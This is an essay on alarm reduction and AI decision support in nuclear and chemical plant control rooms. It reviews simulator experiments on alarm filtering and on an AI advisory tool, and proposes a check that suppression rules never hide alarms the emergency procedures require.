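Here *p* is the chance of the fault, *h* is the share of faults that raise the alarm, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm when there is no fault. Suppose a fault occurs in one shift out of 1,000. With a setpoint close to the normal reading, the alarm catches 99% of faults but also comes on in 2% of shifts without one. Moving the setpoint further out lowers the rates to 90% and 0.1%. The table shows what these invented figures would mean over 100,000 shifts, 100 of them with a fault.

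| | Setpoint close to normal | Setpoint further out |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 90 |
| Missed faults | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 4.7% | 47% |

With the closer setpoint, the alarm is correct about 98% of the time in any given shift, but about 20 out of 21 alarms are false, so an operator can reasonably doubt them.

The operator's doubt then affects how many faults the crew catches. Suppose operators respond in time to 90% of true alarms with the setpoint further out, when about half of all alarms are true, but to only 70% with the closer setpoint, when nearly all are false. The crew would catch 81 of the 100 faults with the setpoint further out and only 69 with the closer one. A designer who judged the alarm by itself would still choose the closer setpoint. It would be the better choice only if operators responded in time to at least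 82% of its true alarms.

Operators' habit of looking for confirmation helps a lot. Suppose a second instrument reads abnormally in 95% of real faults and 5% of false alarms. If it reads abnormally when the sensitive alarm sounds, the chance of a real fault rises from 4.7% to 48%. If a third instrument of the same quality also reads abnormally, the chance rises to 95%. Confirmation works only if the instruments do not share a cause of error, such as a common power supply, and if no rule has hidden the confirming alarm as redundant.

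Most alarms in a flood are true, but operators can carry over habits from quiet shifts with many false alarms. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, operators in normal conditions sensibly check a series of largely unrelated readings. Once a fault begins, they do better to compare readings that usually change together, because these show which system has failed. An operator who expects another false alarm may be slow to switch.

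### Early tests of alarm reduction

The first experiments examined whether crews would find faults more easily with fewer alarms. Researchers at Halden tested HALO in 1982 with students, who had to identify faults in a simulated reactor from still pictures of the alarm display. The students were more accurate with a filtered list, but only for some faults, and they were no faster.

A more realistic test followed in 1985. Seven crews of two operators worked through 12 simulated events with three versions of the alarm system: unfiltered text, filtered text, and filtered text combined with diagrams. HALO removed about half of the alarms, and operators could not retrieve them. The filtering made no significant difference to diagnoses, checks or actions. Operators detected 81% of faults that came early in an event but only 51% of those that came late, when many alarms were already on. Filtering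 did not lessen this decline, even though its main purpose was to help operators notice a new fault among many alarms.

Mitsubishi's Dynamic Priorities Alarm System (DPAS) did better in the same situation. It kept its alarms on the tiles but coloured them by importance: red for faults that required action, yellow for cautions and green for changes of status. Nine crews of three experienced operators used either DPAS or an alarm system without these features. Both groups identified the first fault equally quickly, but crews with DPAS found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios and took action sooner in two. Fujita, who reported the tests, concluded that DPAS made operators less fixated on the first fault.

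This is encouraging for cases like the pump trip that conceals a closed valve, where the main danger is that the crew stops looking after finding one fault. It does not show that hiding alarms would have the same benefit, because DPAS crews could still see the less important alarms, whereas HALO's filter had removed them.

Fink and colleagues (1992) tested a narrower skill for EPRI. Fifteen licensed operators had to extract information from alarms on a simulator, with no plant to control. With a screen that left out the alarms that normally accompany a reactor and turbine trip, operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical tile display. However, one operator objected, much as the Finnish operator did later, that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. Operators generally got information faster from tiles than from a screen, and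 the screen worked best as an addition to the tiles.

### Six crews at Halden

These experiments often changed several things at once, so it was hard to tell whether the rules or the display had caused the results. Brookhaven National Laboratory designed an experiment at Halden to separate the two effects. It compared three displays, three levels of alarm reduction, and two ways of handling unimportant alarms, which were either suppressed or put on a separate low-priority list. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers tested eight.

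The twelve operators came from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland and had 2 to 18 years of control room experience. They worked in six crews of two, on a simulator closely based on their plant. Each crew used every combination in one easier and one harder event, for 16 runs per crew and 96 in all. The events lasted 30 to 45 minutes and ranged from a turbine trip to a ruptured steam generator tube.

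The researchers measured performance in several ways:

- **State of the plant.** They compared five important readings with those from an ideal response to the same event.
- **Operators' actions.** An expert recorded which of the expected observations and actions each crew completed.
- **Situation awareness.** Three times in each run, the simulator stopped and the screens went blank. The operators then answered questions about what had happened, what was happening and what would happen next.
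- **Workload.** Operators rated mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and other factors on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. Although the strongest rules removed about three quarters of the alarms, the plant's state did not differ significantly between the alarm systems. Differences in the operators' actions and workload were modest and mostly depended on how difficult the event was.

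The operators had much clearer opinions. All twelve ranked the unreduced alarms last, and ten preferred the strongest reduction. Ten also preferred suppressing alarms to showing them in a separate low-priority list. They found little of use in that list and worried that it might distract someone or that someone in a hurry might read the wrong list. They still wanted to be able to call up the suppressed alarms.

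The operators' support for strong alarm reduction was conditional. One supported it only if the logic was completely correct, and several worried that the strongest rules might remove something important. They also opposed letting operators change the amount of reduction during an event, because a colleague might not realise that alarms were missing. Several said they had mainly noticed the benefit after the disturbance was over. This may explain part of the gap between their opinions and their performance, since a tidier list at that point cannot improve decisions the crew has already made.

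### Why the results differ

Experienced operators can compensate for a poor alarm display. In the Halden experiment, they switched from the list to the tiles when there were too many alarms, and one stopped using the alarm system once he recognised the event. The simulator's trend graphs and good overview diagrams also gave the crews plenty of other information. Brookhaven National Laboratory had deliberately tested only well-designed alarm systems, which probably reduced the differences further. The laboratory suggested repeating part of the experiment in a conventional control room, where operators depend more on alarms.

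The students in the first HALO test could not compensate in this way because they had little experience and only a still picture to look at, so a shorter list made more difference. The operators in Fink's study also had only the alarms to work with, and their task was close to what the software did for them. Reducing alarms seems to help most when people have to find something in the alarm list, which is only a small part of the job in a full control room.

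The type of event also matters, since DPAS helped with second faults in three scenarios but not in the fourth. The HALO and DPAS experiments used different rules, displays and faults, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results, and the evidence is not enough to credit the colours alone.

Small samples make weak effects hard to detect. If two alarm systems were equally good and each of six crews happened to do better with one or the other, all six would do better with the same system about 3% of the time, and at least five would do so about 22% of the time. A result of five to one would be weak evidence. Brookhaven National Laboratory used a statistical method that draws on more of the data, but it still had only six crews. It also ran many tests and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten. It therefore warned that some of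 the effects would be spurious.

The evidence that operators preferred suppression is stronger. If they had no preference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. That figure holds only if the two members of each crew formed their opinions independently.

The operators did not identify any important information that the rules had removed, but the crews used the strongest rules in only 24 of the 96 runs, which is too few to rule out rare failures. If those rules hid something important in one event in ten, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing no such case in 24 runs. At one event in a hundred, the chance would be 79%. The experiment is good evidence that crews can work with far fewer alarms in ordinary simulated events, but much weaker evidence that the rules are safe in unusual ones.

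### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Tests of AI advice face the same problems, and often use students instead of operators. In a 2012 nuclear study, Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a tool for choosing abnormal operating procedures. According to a summary in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the tool reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

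Abbas and several of the same researchers worked on a larger experiment using a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, were divided into four equal groups. The first group had plain white alarms and paper procedures. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI advisory tool.

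Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the tool works. Its main part is a dynamic influence diagram, a model that combines the plant's physical equations with probabilities. The model looks for contradictions, such as a low nitrogen flow when the automatic controller should be keeping it high, and infers a fault that would explain them. It then predicts the next ten minutes in steps of one minute and compares the possible actions by their expected utility:

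EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a, readings) × U(outcome)

For each action, the model multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A tank explosion, for instance, counts as a loss of about $1 million. The model recommends the action with the highest total, but it works with ranges instead of exact numbers, so a second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, chooses a precise setting. In one case the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and the second program suggested 5.6. The tool ignores the second program's setting if it falls outside the model's range.

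Each participant faced three events. In the first, the pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the backup was slow to start. The third was an alarm flood caused by a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test.

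Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed results from 87 of the volunteers. Colouring the alarms by priority made little difference in the two simpler events. In the flood, the group with coloured alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with white ones, and kept the reactor under control for longer. This fits the idea that ranking matters most when there are many alarms to choose from. But it was one of 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance.

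The AI tool showed the opposite pattern. The table compares the 21 people who had the tool with the 21 who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI.

| Measure | Pressure controller failed | Nitrogen supply failed | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No significant difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not measured |
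| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Accuracy of the setting | No significant difference | Better with AI | No significant difference |
| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The tool made people faster in the simpler events, partly because it detected the fault early and gave instructions for responding. It did not measurably reduce errors in any event, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect. With 21 people in each group, even a drop in the error rate from 50% to 25% would fail a standard significance test more often than not.

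The lack of benefit during the alarm flood is more worrying, since operators most need help then. The event may have been an unusually hard test for the tool, because nobody in the control room could repair the fault. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had also found it impractical to model the whole plant, so the tool used a simpler model for this event. Even so, a real alarm flood is likely to involve equipment that a model covers poorly.

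### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the AI tool reduced workload but might also reduce situation awareness. Their evidence on workload is mixed. The group with AI reported significantly less frustration, but the groups did not differ significantly in overall score on the NASA questionnaire, mental demand, time pressure or effort. Smartwatches recorded a lower average heart rate with AI, but the difference was borderline significant. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose during the alarm flood.

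Participants rated their own situation awareness on a questionnaire after each event, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers also tested awareness during the events by asking questions and scoring the answers from 1 to 5, and the AI group did significantly worse overall on this test. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about what was happening.

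Abbas and colleagues recorded where people looked and found that, while a critical alarm was on, those with the AI tool paid more attention to its advice than to the procedures. This is consistent with the explanation Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose, though reading advice instead of a procedure does not by itself mean that someone understands less.

The scores are also hard to compare because the AI group was given different questions, according to the list Amazu and colleagues published. Early in an event, for example, researchers asked other participants which of two alarms they should check first and why, while the question listed for the AI group was about what the tool's advice concerned. A lower score could therefore mean that people understood the plant less well, or only that they had paid little attention to the advice.

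The results within the AI group make the second possibility harder to dismiss. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who followed the tool's suggested settings more closely tended to score higher on these questions. The opposite would be more likely if dependence on the tool were the main cause of low awareness. However, people who followed the advice closely would also find it easier to answer questions about it. The experiment is a reason to take the loss of awareness seriously, but it does not establish how large the loss is.

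### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means accepting advice without checking it well enough to notice when it is wrong. The formaldehyde experiment could not measure this directly, because no group received deliberately wrong advice. Faster responses are an improvement only when the tool is right, because an over-reliant operator who receives wrong advice makes the wrong change sooner.

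This danger can be hard to see when a tool is usually right. Suppose its advice is correct in 95 of 100 events, while unaided operators choose correctly in 90. Operators who always followed the tool would do better on average. But if its five failures all came in unfamiliar events, those operators would choose wrongly in all five. Measuring average performance in familiar scenarios would not reveal this.

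Many participants instead made too little use of the tool. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several did not immediately notice its suggestions and that some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the ordinary procedures. Others tried to follow both the procedures and the AI's suggestions, but became confused when the two seemed to conflict and stopped using the AI. The suggestions were similar to the procedures but shorter, so some of these conflicts may only have been differences in wording.

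The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but Amazu and colleagues observed that none of them managed to do so during the flood. The other alarms kept sounding, and people felt compelled to deal with them. An advisory tool that recommends a single priority but leaves the rest of the alarm system unchanged may fail for the same reason.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use AI advice mainly when they are too short of time to follow the normal procedures, so that they keep their understanding of the plant the rest of the time. Some participants chose to use the tool this way. But time is shortest in an alarm flood, where the tool gave almost no measurable benefit. Operators who used it only in emergencies would also have little practice in judging its advice.

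Software could also detect signs that an operator is struggling. Abbas and colleagues trained a program on plant readings, alarms and the participants' actions in the control system. In the alarm flood, it predicted with 95.8% accuracy which participants would fail, often well before they did. The software could then call in a supervisor or a second operator instead of showing more advice on the screen. But the program was trained on fewer than 50 people using one simulated plant, and experienced crews may show different signs of trouble.

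All these papers draw on the same experimental programme, so they do not confirm one another independently. Amazu and colleagues list the lack of working control room operators as one of the programme's limitations. Licensed operators might compensate for poor advice, as the Finnish crews compensated for poor alarm displays, or they might trust a tool more after months of correct advice. A study to find out would need professional crews, events that the tool's model does not cover, and some wrong advice.

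## Checking a tool against emergency procedures

Simulator experiments cover only the events that researchers choose, so they can miss an event in which an alarm tool hides something important. Engineers can also search for such events on paper, before any operator uses the tool. Emergency procedures state much of what a crew will need to know, and engineers can compare this with what the tool would leave on the display.

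American regulators already use a similar comparison for whole control rooms. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how NRC staff review a new design. Under this model, designers carry out a task analysis, which lists the alarms, readings and controls that operators need for each task, and then confirm that the control room provides them. The steps and formulas below illustrate how the same idea applies to alarm reduction, but they are not an official method.

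### Listing what the crew needs

The check has four steps:

1. Go through the procedures and list every entry condition, decision and caution.
2. For each one, list the alarms and readings it depends on, with any acceptable substitutes.
3. Write down the plant states in which the crew could need it.
4. For each of those states, work out what the tool would show, and confirm that the needed items are there.

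The table applies the first three steps to lines from Florida Power Corporation's instructions for the Crystal River panel. The last column is an interpretation, because the instructions do not list plant states.

| Line in the procedure | Kind | What the crew needs to see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| If coolant pressure is below 1,500 pounds per square inch, refer to the emergency operating procedure | Entry condition | Coolant pressure, or the alarm and status light of the channel that tripped | Whenever the reactor should be at full pressure |
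| If the building isolation system has operated and is in bypass, close the cooling-water valves to the main coolant pumps | Decision | Whether the system has operated, whether it is in bypass, and the positions of eight valves | While the surge tank is low |
| Running more than one pump can raise the pressure and make relief valves leak | Caution | The number of pumps running and the system pressure | While the crew looks for the cause of the low level |

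Much of this is status information. A rule that separates status messages from alarms could remove the "isolation system operated" message, which gives the crew one of the facts it needs to decide what to do about the valves. The rule is acceptable only if another display shows that fact.

Crews need an alarm more for conditions that send them to a different section of the emergency procedures than for a step that tells them to check a pressure. Somebody will look at the gauge during that step, but one of these conditions can become true while everyone is busy with something else. A 1985 study by the engineering firm MPR Associates found that operators use alarms to recognise these moments, according to the NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), review guidelines written by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Engineers should therefore mark these conditions in the list as needing an alarm, even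 if a gauge shows the same reading.

### The condition to be met

If N(x) is the set of items that the procedures need in plant state *x*, and S(x) is the set of items that the display shows, the tool passes if:

N(x) ⊆ S(x) for every plant state x

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The display must show everything the procedures need, and may show more. The check fails if the tool hides a needed item or if the plant has no instrument that supplies it. In the second case, changing the tool's rules will not help.

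An item counts as shown only if the crew can tell its actual value from the display. If a filter can darken the tile for low nitrogen pressure, the crew cannot tell from a dark tile whether the pressure is low, so the item fails the check even when the pressure is normal.

Sometimes a procedure accepts any one of several signs. If G is the set of acceptable signs, at least one of them must be on the display:

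G ∩ S(x) ≠ ∅

Two rules that are harmless separately can easily break this weaker condition together. In the invented example of the failed pump, either low-flow alarm could have alerted the crew to the blocked pipe, but two rules together hid both. Each rule would have passed if checked on its own.

Nobody can test every plant state individually. The 751 alarm signals on the simulator that Langstrand and colleagues used have more than 10²²⁶ combinations of on and off, though most are physically impossible. If a tool uses written rules, engineers can instead compare each rule with each item the crew could need. They check whether the condition that switches the rule on can overlap with the states in which the crew could need the item. For 80 rules and 500 items, this takes 40,000 comparisons. Testing every pair of rules against every item takes about 1.6 million, which is still easy for a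 computer. Engineers should treat any overlap that looks possible as a failure until someone shows that it cannot happen.

The shortcut does not work for a neural network because it has no written conditions to compare. Engineers have to test it statistically instead.

### A suppression rule that fails

Two alarm tiles at Crystal River show how a sensible rule can fail. One warns of a leak in the reactor building's cooling water. For the building's fan coolers, it lights when the flow into a cooler exceeds the flow out by at least 90 gallons a minute. Florida Power Corporation lists three signs that confirm the leak: a low-flow alarm for the fans, a falling level in the surge tank and a high-temperature alarm on the affected equipment. The operator must then turn to AP-330, the procedure for loss of cooling water, and isolate the leaking equipment.

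The other tile is the low-flow alarm, which lights if the flow out of any of the three fan coolers, A, B or C, drops below 400 gallons a minute. It also lights whenever an operator shuts a fan down and its valve closes. The instructions describe this as an expected alarm, which makes it an obvious target for suppression. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that keeps the low-flow tile dark while any of the three fans is off.

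Now suppose that fan A is off, fans B and C are running, and the cooler of fan B starts to leak badly enough to trigger both alarms. The leak tile lights. The low-flow tile should confirm the leak, but the rule keeps it dark because fan A is off. In this state:

- N(x) = low-flow alarm, surge tank level, equipment temperature
- S(x) = surge tank level, equipment temperature

N(x) is not contained in S(x), so the rule fails. The dark low-flow tile could also mislead an operator. The leak tile covers ten measuring points, and the operator may rule out the three for the fans and start with the other seven. At 90 gallons a minute, the system would lose 900 gallons during a ten-minute search.

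The table compares this rule with two corrected versions. In every version, fan A is off.

| Rule | Leak at fan B | Leak at fan A | No leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tile dark while any fan is off | Fails | Fails | Tile dark |
| Ignore only fan A's low flow while fan A is off | Passes | Fails | Tile dark |
| As above, but show fan A's low flow again if the leak alarm for fan A comes on | Passes | Passes | Tile dark |

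The leak at fan A is less clear-cut. With the fan off and its valve closed, the flow would be low even without a leak, so the low-flow alarm does little to confirm one. But a dark tile is still misleading, because it suggests the flow is normal.

All three rules remove one alarm in an ordinary fan shutdown, so they would score equally on a count of removed alarms, but only the last rule passes the check.

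The result also depends on how engineers group the substitutes. If they treat the three confirming signs as interchangeable, the original rule passes, since the falling tank level also confirms the leak. But the tank level shows only that water is escaping somewhere. The low-flow and temperature alarms help locate the leak, and the temperature alarm may come later because the equipment needs time to warm up. Engineers should therefore group signs by what operators can learn from each one.

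### Ranked lists and what a crew can read in time

A tool that only ranks alarms always passes the check, because every alarm is somewhere on the list. But an alarm in 90th place may be no more useful than a hidden one. For a ranked list, the check has to include time:

p / (r − λ) ≤ T − a

Here *p* is the item's place on the list, *r* is the number of messages the crew can read per minute, and λ is the number of new alarms per minute that arrive above it. *T* is the time from the alarm to the deadline for completing the response, and *a* is the time the response takes, including a safety margin. If λ is as large as *r*, the crew never reaches the item.

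According to the NRC's 2000 guidelines, Hollywell and Marshall (1994) found that operators preferred at most 15 messages a minute and missed more alarms when messages came faster. Fifteen is an optimistic value for *r*, because a crew in an emergency does much more than read alarms. Suppose a needed alarm is 12th on the list and ten alarms that rank above it arrive every minute. Reading 15 a minute, the crew moves five places closer to it each minute and reaches it after 12/5, or 2.4 minutes. If the crew has five minutes and the response takes three, the crew finishes 24 seconds too late and the list fails. If the alarm were eighth, the crew would reach it after 1.6 minutes and the list would pass.

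At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 a minute. If a list had put each new alarm at the top, a crew reading 15 a minute would have fallen further behind every minute. Under the NRC's 2000 guidelines, every high-priority alarm should also be visible without scrolling or changing pages, however fast the crew reads, so *p* in the formula must also be no larger than the number of lines on the first screen.

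Designers can use the task analysis to estimate how much time operators have for an action and how much they need. Under the NRC model, designers should document both estimates and a margin for important actions, counting small steps such as acknowledging an alarm or selecting a procedure. Some control rooms use these times to rank alarms. In Électricité de France's N4 control room, red alarms need action within 5 to 15 minutes and yellow ones can wait longer. The designers automated any action needed within five minutes.

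The timed check is weaker than the set condition because it relies on estimates of human speed, which should be treated with caution. In a 1998 study described in the NRC's guidelines, Roth and O'Hara watched five crews train on a simulator with a new alarm panel of 254 message windows. Each window showed only the most important alarm in its group, with a symbol if others were waiting. Operators said that when many messages were waiting, they sometimes had no time to look at them. In a fast event, engineers should therefore not count an alarm as shown if it is suppressed or behind another screen.

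The ranking can also be wrong for the step the crew has reached. Hickling (1994), who described the alarm system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor, argued that an alarm's significance depends on its urgency, its consequences for safety and for production, and its relevance to the current task. No single scale captures all four factors. Designers can set the first three in advance to some extent, but relevance to the task changes with each page of the procedure. If the procedures are on a computer, the software could move the alarms needed for the current step up the list.

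### What review guidance requires

The NRC's current alarm guidelines are in O'Hara and Fleger (2020), *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines (NUREG-0700, Revision 3)*. They build on the 2000 guidelines (NUREG/CR-6684). The table quotes the criteria most relevant to the procedure check.

| Subject | Criterion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what gets an alarm | NUREG-0700, 4.1.1-1 | Reasons for an alarm include "monitoring emergency procedure decision points" |
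| Alarm floods | NUREG-0700, 4.1.2-1 | Urgent and safety-related alarms must support detection "under all alarm loading conditions" |
| Hiding consequential alarms | NUREG-0700, 4.1.2-9 | Allowed "so long as this does not interfere with the user's situational awareness" |
| Understanding the result | NUREG-0700, 4.1.2-11 | "it should be possible to view the inputs to the alarm processing system" |
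| Suppression | NUREG-0700, 4.1.3-2 | "the user should be able to access the alarm information that is not displayed" |
| Filtering | NUREG-0700, 4.1.3-3 | Only for alarms with "no current operational significance" |
| Matching the procedures | NUREG/CR-6684, 4.1-5 | Alarm displays should match the "terminology used in the plant emergency operating procedures" |

The filtering criterion comes closest to the set condition. The NRC applies it to the crew's monitoring, diagnosis, decisions, alarm response and "procedure execution", so a filter that removed an alarm needed for a procedure step would clearly violate it. The criterion on matching the procedures also covers setpoints. If an alarm comes on at one pressure and the procedure calls for action at another, the crew could wrongly conclude from the alarm that the pressure has reached the limit for action.

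The criterion on consequential alarms has become harder to check on paper. In 2000, the NRC allowed designers to suppress these alarms if this did not interfere with "the operators' use of alarm information", which engineers can check by listing the uses. The 2020 version refers to situation awareness, which is broader but has to be tested with people. However, the accompanying explanation gives two specific conditions for designers to meet. Operators must not need the hidden alarms for other tasks, and they must know that the system has hidden something. The rule for the Crystal River fans would fail the first condition, and also the second unless the display marked the suppression.

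Experiments with students suggest another reason to keep confirming alarms visible. According to the NRC's 2000 guidelines, McDonald and colleagues told participants that a particular alarm had a 50% chance of being true, but the participants became more confident in it as more alarms lit up around it. Suppressing related alarms could therefore make operators doubt a true one. Showing them could also make operators trust a false one, since a single faulty sensor could set off several alarms that seem to confirm one another.

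The procedure check goes further than the NRC's review model, which requires designers to compare the control room with the task analysis only for a sample of operating conditions. Under the model, designers must record a discrepancy if a needed display is missing or has the wrong range or precision. A tool cannot pass by showing everything, because they must also record a discrepancy if a display serves no task. Such displays make the useful ones harder to find.

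The sample must be demanding and include failures of instruments and of the alarm system itself, sudden increases in the number of signals, and tasks that detailed procedures do not cover. It should not overrepresent familiar textbook accidents. Designers then test the complete control room with crews on a simulator, which can reveal problems that no list would contain, such as a displayed alarm that nobody notices. But a sample cannot show that a tool never hides a needed item. For written rules, the overlap comparison comes much closer to showing this, provided the list of needs is complete.

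EPRI's 2005 requirements call for part of the alarm system to run on equipment qualified for accident conditions, so that operators keep a minimum set of alarms. Engineers should repeat the procedure check with only that part working. EPRI also wants operators to be able to test the system from end to end, to show that it has no "silent" failures. IEC 62241 (2004), the international standard on alarm functions and presentation in nuclear control rooms, covers the same subject as the American guidelines.

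The evidence behind these criteria varies. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues' *The Use of Simulation in the Development of Human Factors Guidelines* explains that some guidelines rest on experiments, some on agreement among existing standards, and others on judgement about good practice. Independent reviewers checked them all. For example, the support for keeping suppressed alarms accessible comes partly from the twelve Finnish operators at Halden, and the NRC's 2000 guidelines acknowledge that research does not show how far alarms should be reduced. The guidelines are also not binding, since binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, as Roth, O'Hara and colleagues note in a research letter for the NRC.

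### Does naming the fault undo symptom-based procedures?

A tool could pass the whole check and still mislead a crew by naming the wrong fault. Symptom-based procedures exist so that a crew can act safely without a diagnosis, and a tool that puts a diagnosis on the screen seems to work against them. The argument runs as follows:

1. When crews had to name the accident before choosing a procedure, a wrong name led to the wrong actions.
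2. Symptom-based procedures prevent this, because the crew acts on plant readings whatever the cause.
3. An advisory tool puts the name of a fault in front of the crew, often before the crew has checked the readings.
4. The crew will let that name influence which procedure it opens, which steps it hurries through and how it interprets later readings.
5. The tool is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar events and multiple failures, the events for which symptom-based procedures are most valuable.
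6. The tool therefore brings back the old dependence on diagnosis where it is most dangerous.

The first premise is well supported by experience before 1979, and the third describes how such tools work. The fifth is also strong, because a causal program can attribute two real faults to a single shared cause, and a classifier can only choose among the faults it has learned. Even the simple "first-out" alarm in many control rooms, which identifies the first reading to cross its limit before a trip, can mislead. The NRC warns that temperature and level instruments react more slowly than pressure instruments, so the first alarm does not necessarily indicate the first fault.

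The second premise is only partly true, because symptom-based procedures do not remove the need for diagnosis. The NRC gives the example of a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam system. If the radiation monitors on the steam side have failed, the clearest sign is missing, and the slight changes in pressure and level could have other causes. The crew can treat the symptoms by following the procedure, but to recognise the rupture they may need to understand the plant and how several failures could combine.

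Guidance for severe accidents also relies on diagnosis. According to Nuclear Engineering International, crews at boiling water reactors flood the containment if they determine that molten core material has broken through the reactor vessel or that there is a large break in the recirculation pipes. Both are conclusions about what has happened inside the plant, not single readings.

The main reply to the argument is that crews benefit from knowing the cause, and these examples support it. Before a trip, a diagnosis helps them choose an abnormal procedure, since most of the alarm response procedures that Kim, Yoo and Park counted do not name one. After a trip, it helps them anticipate the next problem and stop the fault at its source, as closing the backup valve did at Three Mile Island.

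A tool might still give the wrong diagnosis. In a version of the tube rupture example with invented numbers, the rupture should produce eight signals, but the radiation monitors that supply three of them have failed, so only five appear. On the R₂ score that Song and colleagues used, with *o* as the number of alarms present, the rupture gets 5²/(5 × 8), or 0.63. A small leak elsewhere that explains four of the five signals and predicts one that is absent would get 4²/(5 × 5), or 0.64. The tool would wrongly rank the small leak first, because the missing radiation readings can mislead it just as they can mislead the crew.

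The fourth premise is the main point of dispute. The formaldehyde experiment does not settle it, because it tested neither licensed crews nor deliberately wrong advice. Operators also form diagnoses without a tool, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when it first treated the event as a turbine trip. The fair comparison is therefore between a crew with only its own diagnosis and a crew that also sees the tool's, which can correct the crew's mistake or reinforce it.

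The argument is strongest against tools that control what the crew sees or does. If a diagnosis opens a procedure automatically, or suppresses alarms that do not fit it, an error passes straight into the crew's actions. It is much weaker against a tool that shows its diagnosis on a separate screen and leaves the alarms and procedure entry conditions alone. Designers can build this distinction into the check. If the display depends on the tool's diagnosis *d*, the condition becomes:

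N(x) ⊆ S(x, d) for every plant state x and every diagnosis d

The information operators need for the emergency procedures must stay visible even when the tool's diagnosis is wrong. A tool that hides the alarms expected in a tube rupture would therefore have to keep that information visible in every other accident it might mistake for a tube rupture.

### When the advice and the procedure disagree

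If the entry conditions of an emergency procedure are met and the tool recommends something else, the crew should normally follow the procedure. Its entry conditions are readings that operators can check directly, and the crew has practised it on a simulator. The disagreement is still a reason to recheck those readings. In American control rooms, the shift technical advisor could examine the tool's evidence while the operators continue with the steps.

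A simple calculation supports following the procedure when the tool disagrees with it, but not in every case. If the procedure leads to the right action in 99% of events and the tool in 95%, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right in about 84% of the cases where only one of them is right. If the tool were instead right in 99.5% of events, it would be right in about two-thirds of these cases. A plant would need strong evidence before it trusted a tool more than the procedure. Average accuracy is also a poor guide in unfamiliar events, and if both rely on the same failed sensor, they can agree and both be wrong.

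The right response also depends on the kind of disagreement. Some conflicts are only differences in wording, as may have happened in the formaldehyde experiment. Writing the advice with the procedure's terms and equipment codes would prevent many of these. If the tool recommends a step that appears later in the procedure, the supervisor must find out why the earlier steps come first. For example, opening a valve too early may remove water that the crew needs a few minutes later. An action that is easy to reverse, such as starting a standby pump that no procedure step forbids, carries less risk.

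The case for the procedure is weaker before a reactor trip, because the crew's choice of an abnormal procedure rests on a rough diagnosis. If the tool suggests a different abnormal procedure from the one in use, operators can compare the entry conditions of both. If neither fits and the plant is getting worse, shutting down the reactor moves the crew to procedures that do not depend on the diagnosis.

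### When the procedure does not fit

Sometimes the procedure is wrong for the event. For example, the equipment it calls for may have no power, or its steps may have no effect. Crews then need a recognised way to depart from it, because improvising, whether by an operator or a tool, can make things worse. In the United States, regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would give adequate protection. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, so an advisory tool cannot authorise it.

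As conditions worsen, crews switch to separate severe accident guidelines, which licensed operators can use alone or with technical support staff. At boiling water reactors, the guidelines revised after Fukushima let crews override some automatic protections to keep cooling the core. For example, according to Nuclear Engineering International, crews can override the automatic shutdown that stops a steam-driven cooling pump when its exhaust pressure gets too high. They accept the risk to the pump because losing the core would be worse.

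Overriding a pump's automatic shutdown, as emergency guidelines may direct, can make an alarm tool's rules unsafe. In normal operation, a rule might reasonably hide "exhaust pressure high" because the pump is about to shut itself down. Once the crew has overridden the shutdown, that alarm is the main warning that the pump may soon fail. The procedure check must therefore include plant states that the crew creates by following the guidelines. The tool also needs a way to detect when the crew has overridden a protection, and should then stop applying rules that depend on it.

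If no procedure fits, the list of needed items has no basis, and a tool could pass the check while hiding a reading the crew needs. The critical safety functions provide a fallback. Under the NRC model, designers identify the readings needed to answer five questions about each important plant function. The table applies these questions to an emergency pump that injects water into the reactor, using partly invented examples.

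| Question about the function | Example of a reading |
|---|---|
| Is it needed? | Water level in the reactor falling |
| Is it available? | Power to the pump, water in its supply tank |
| Is it working? | Flow from the pump |
| Is it achieving its purpose? | Water level in the reactor recovering |
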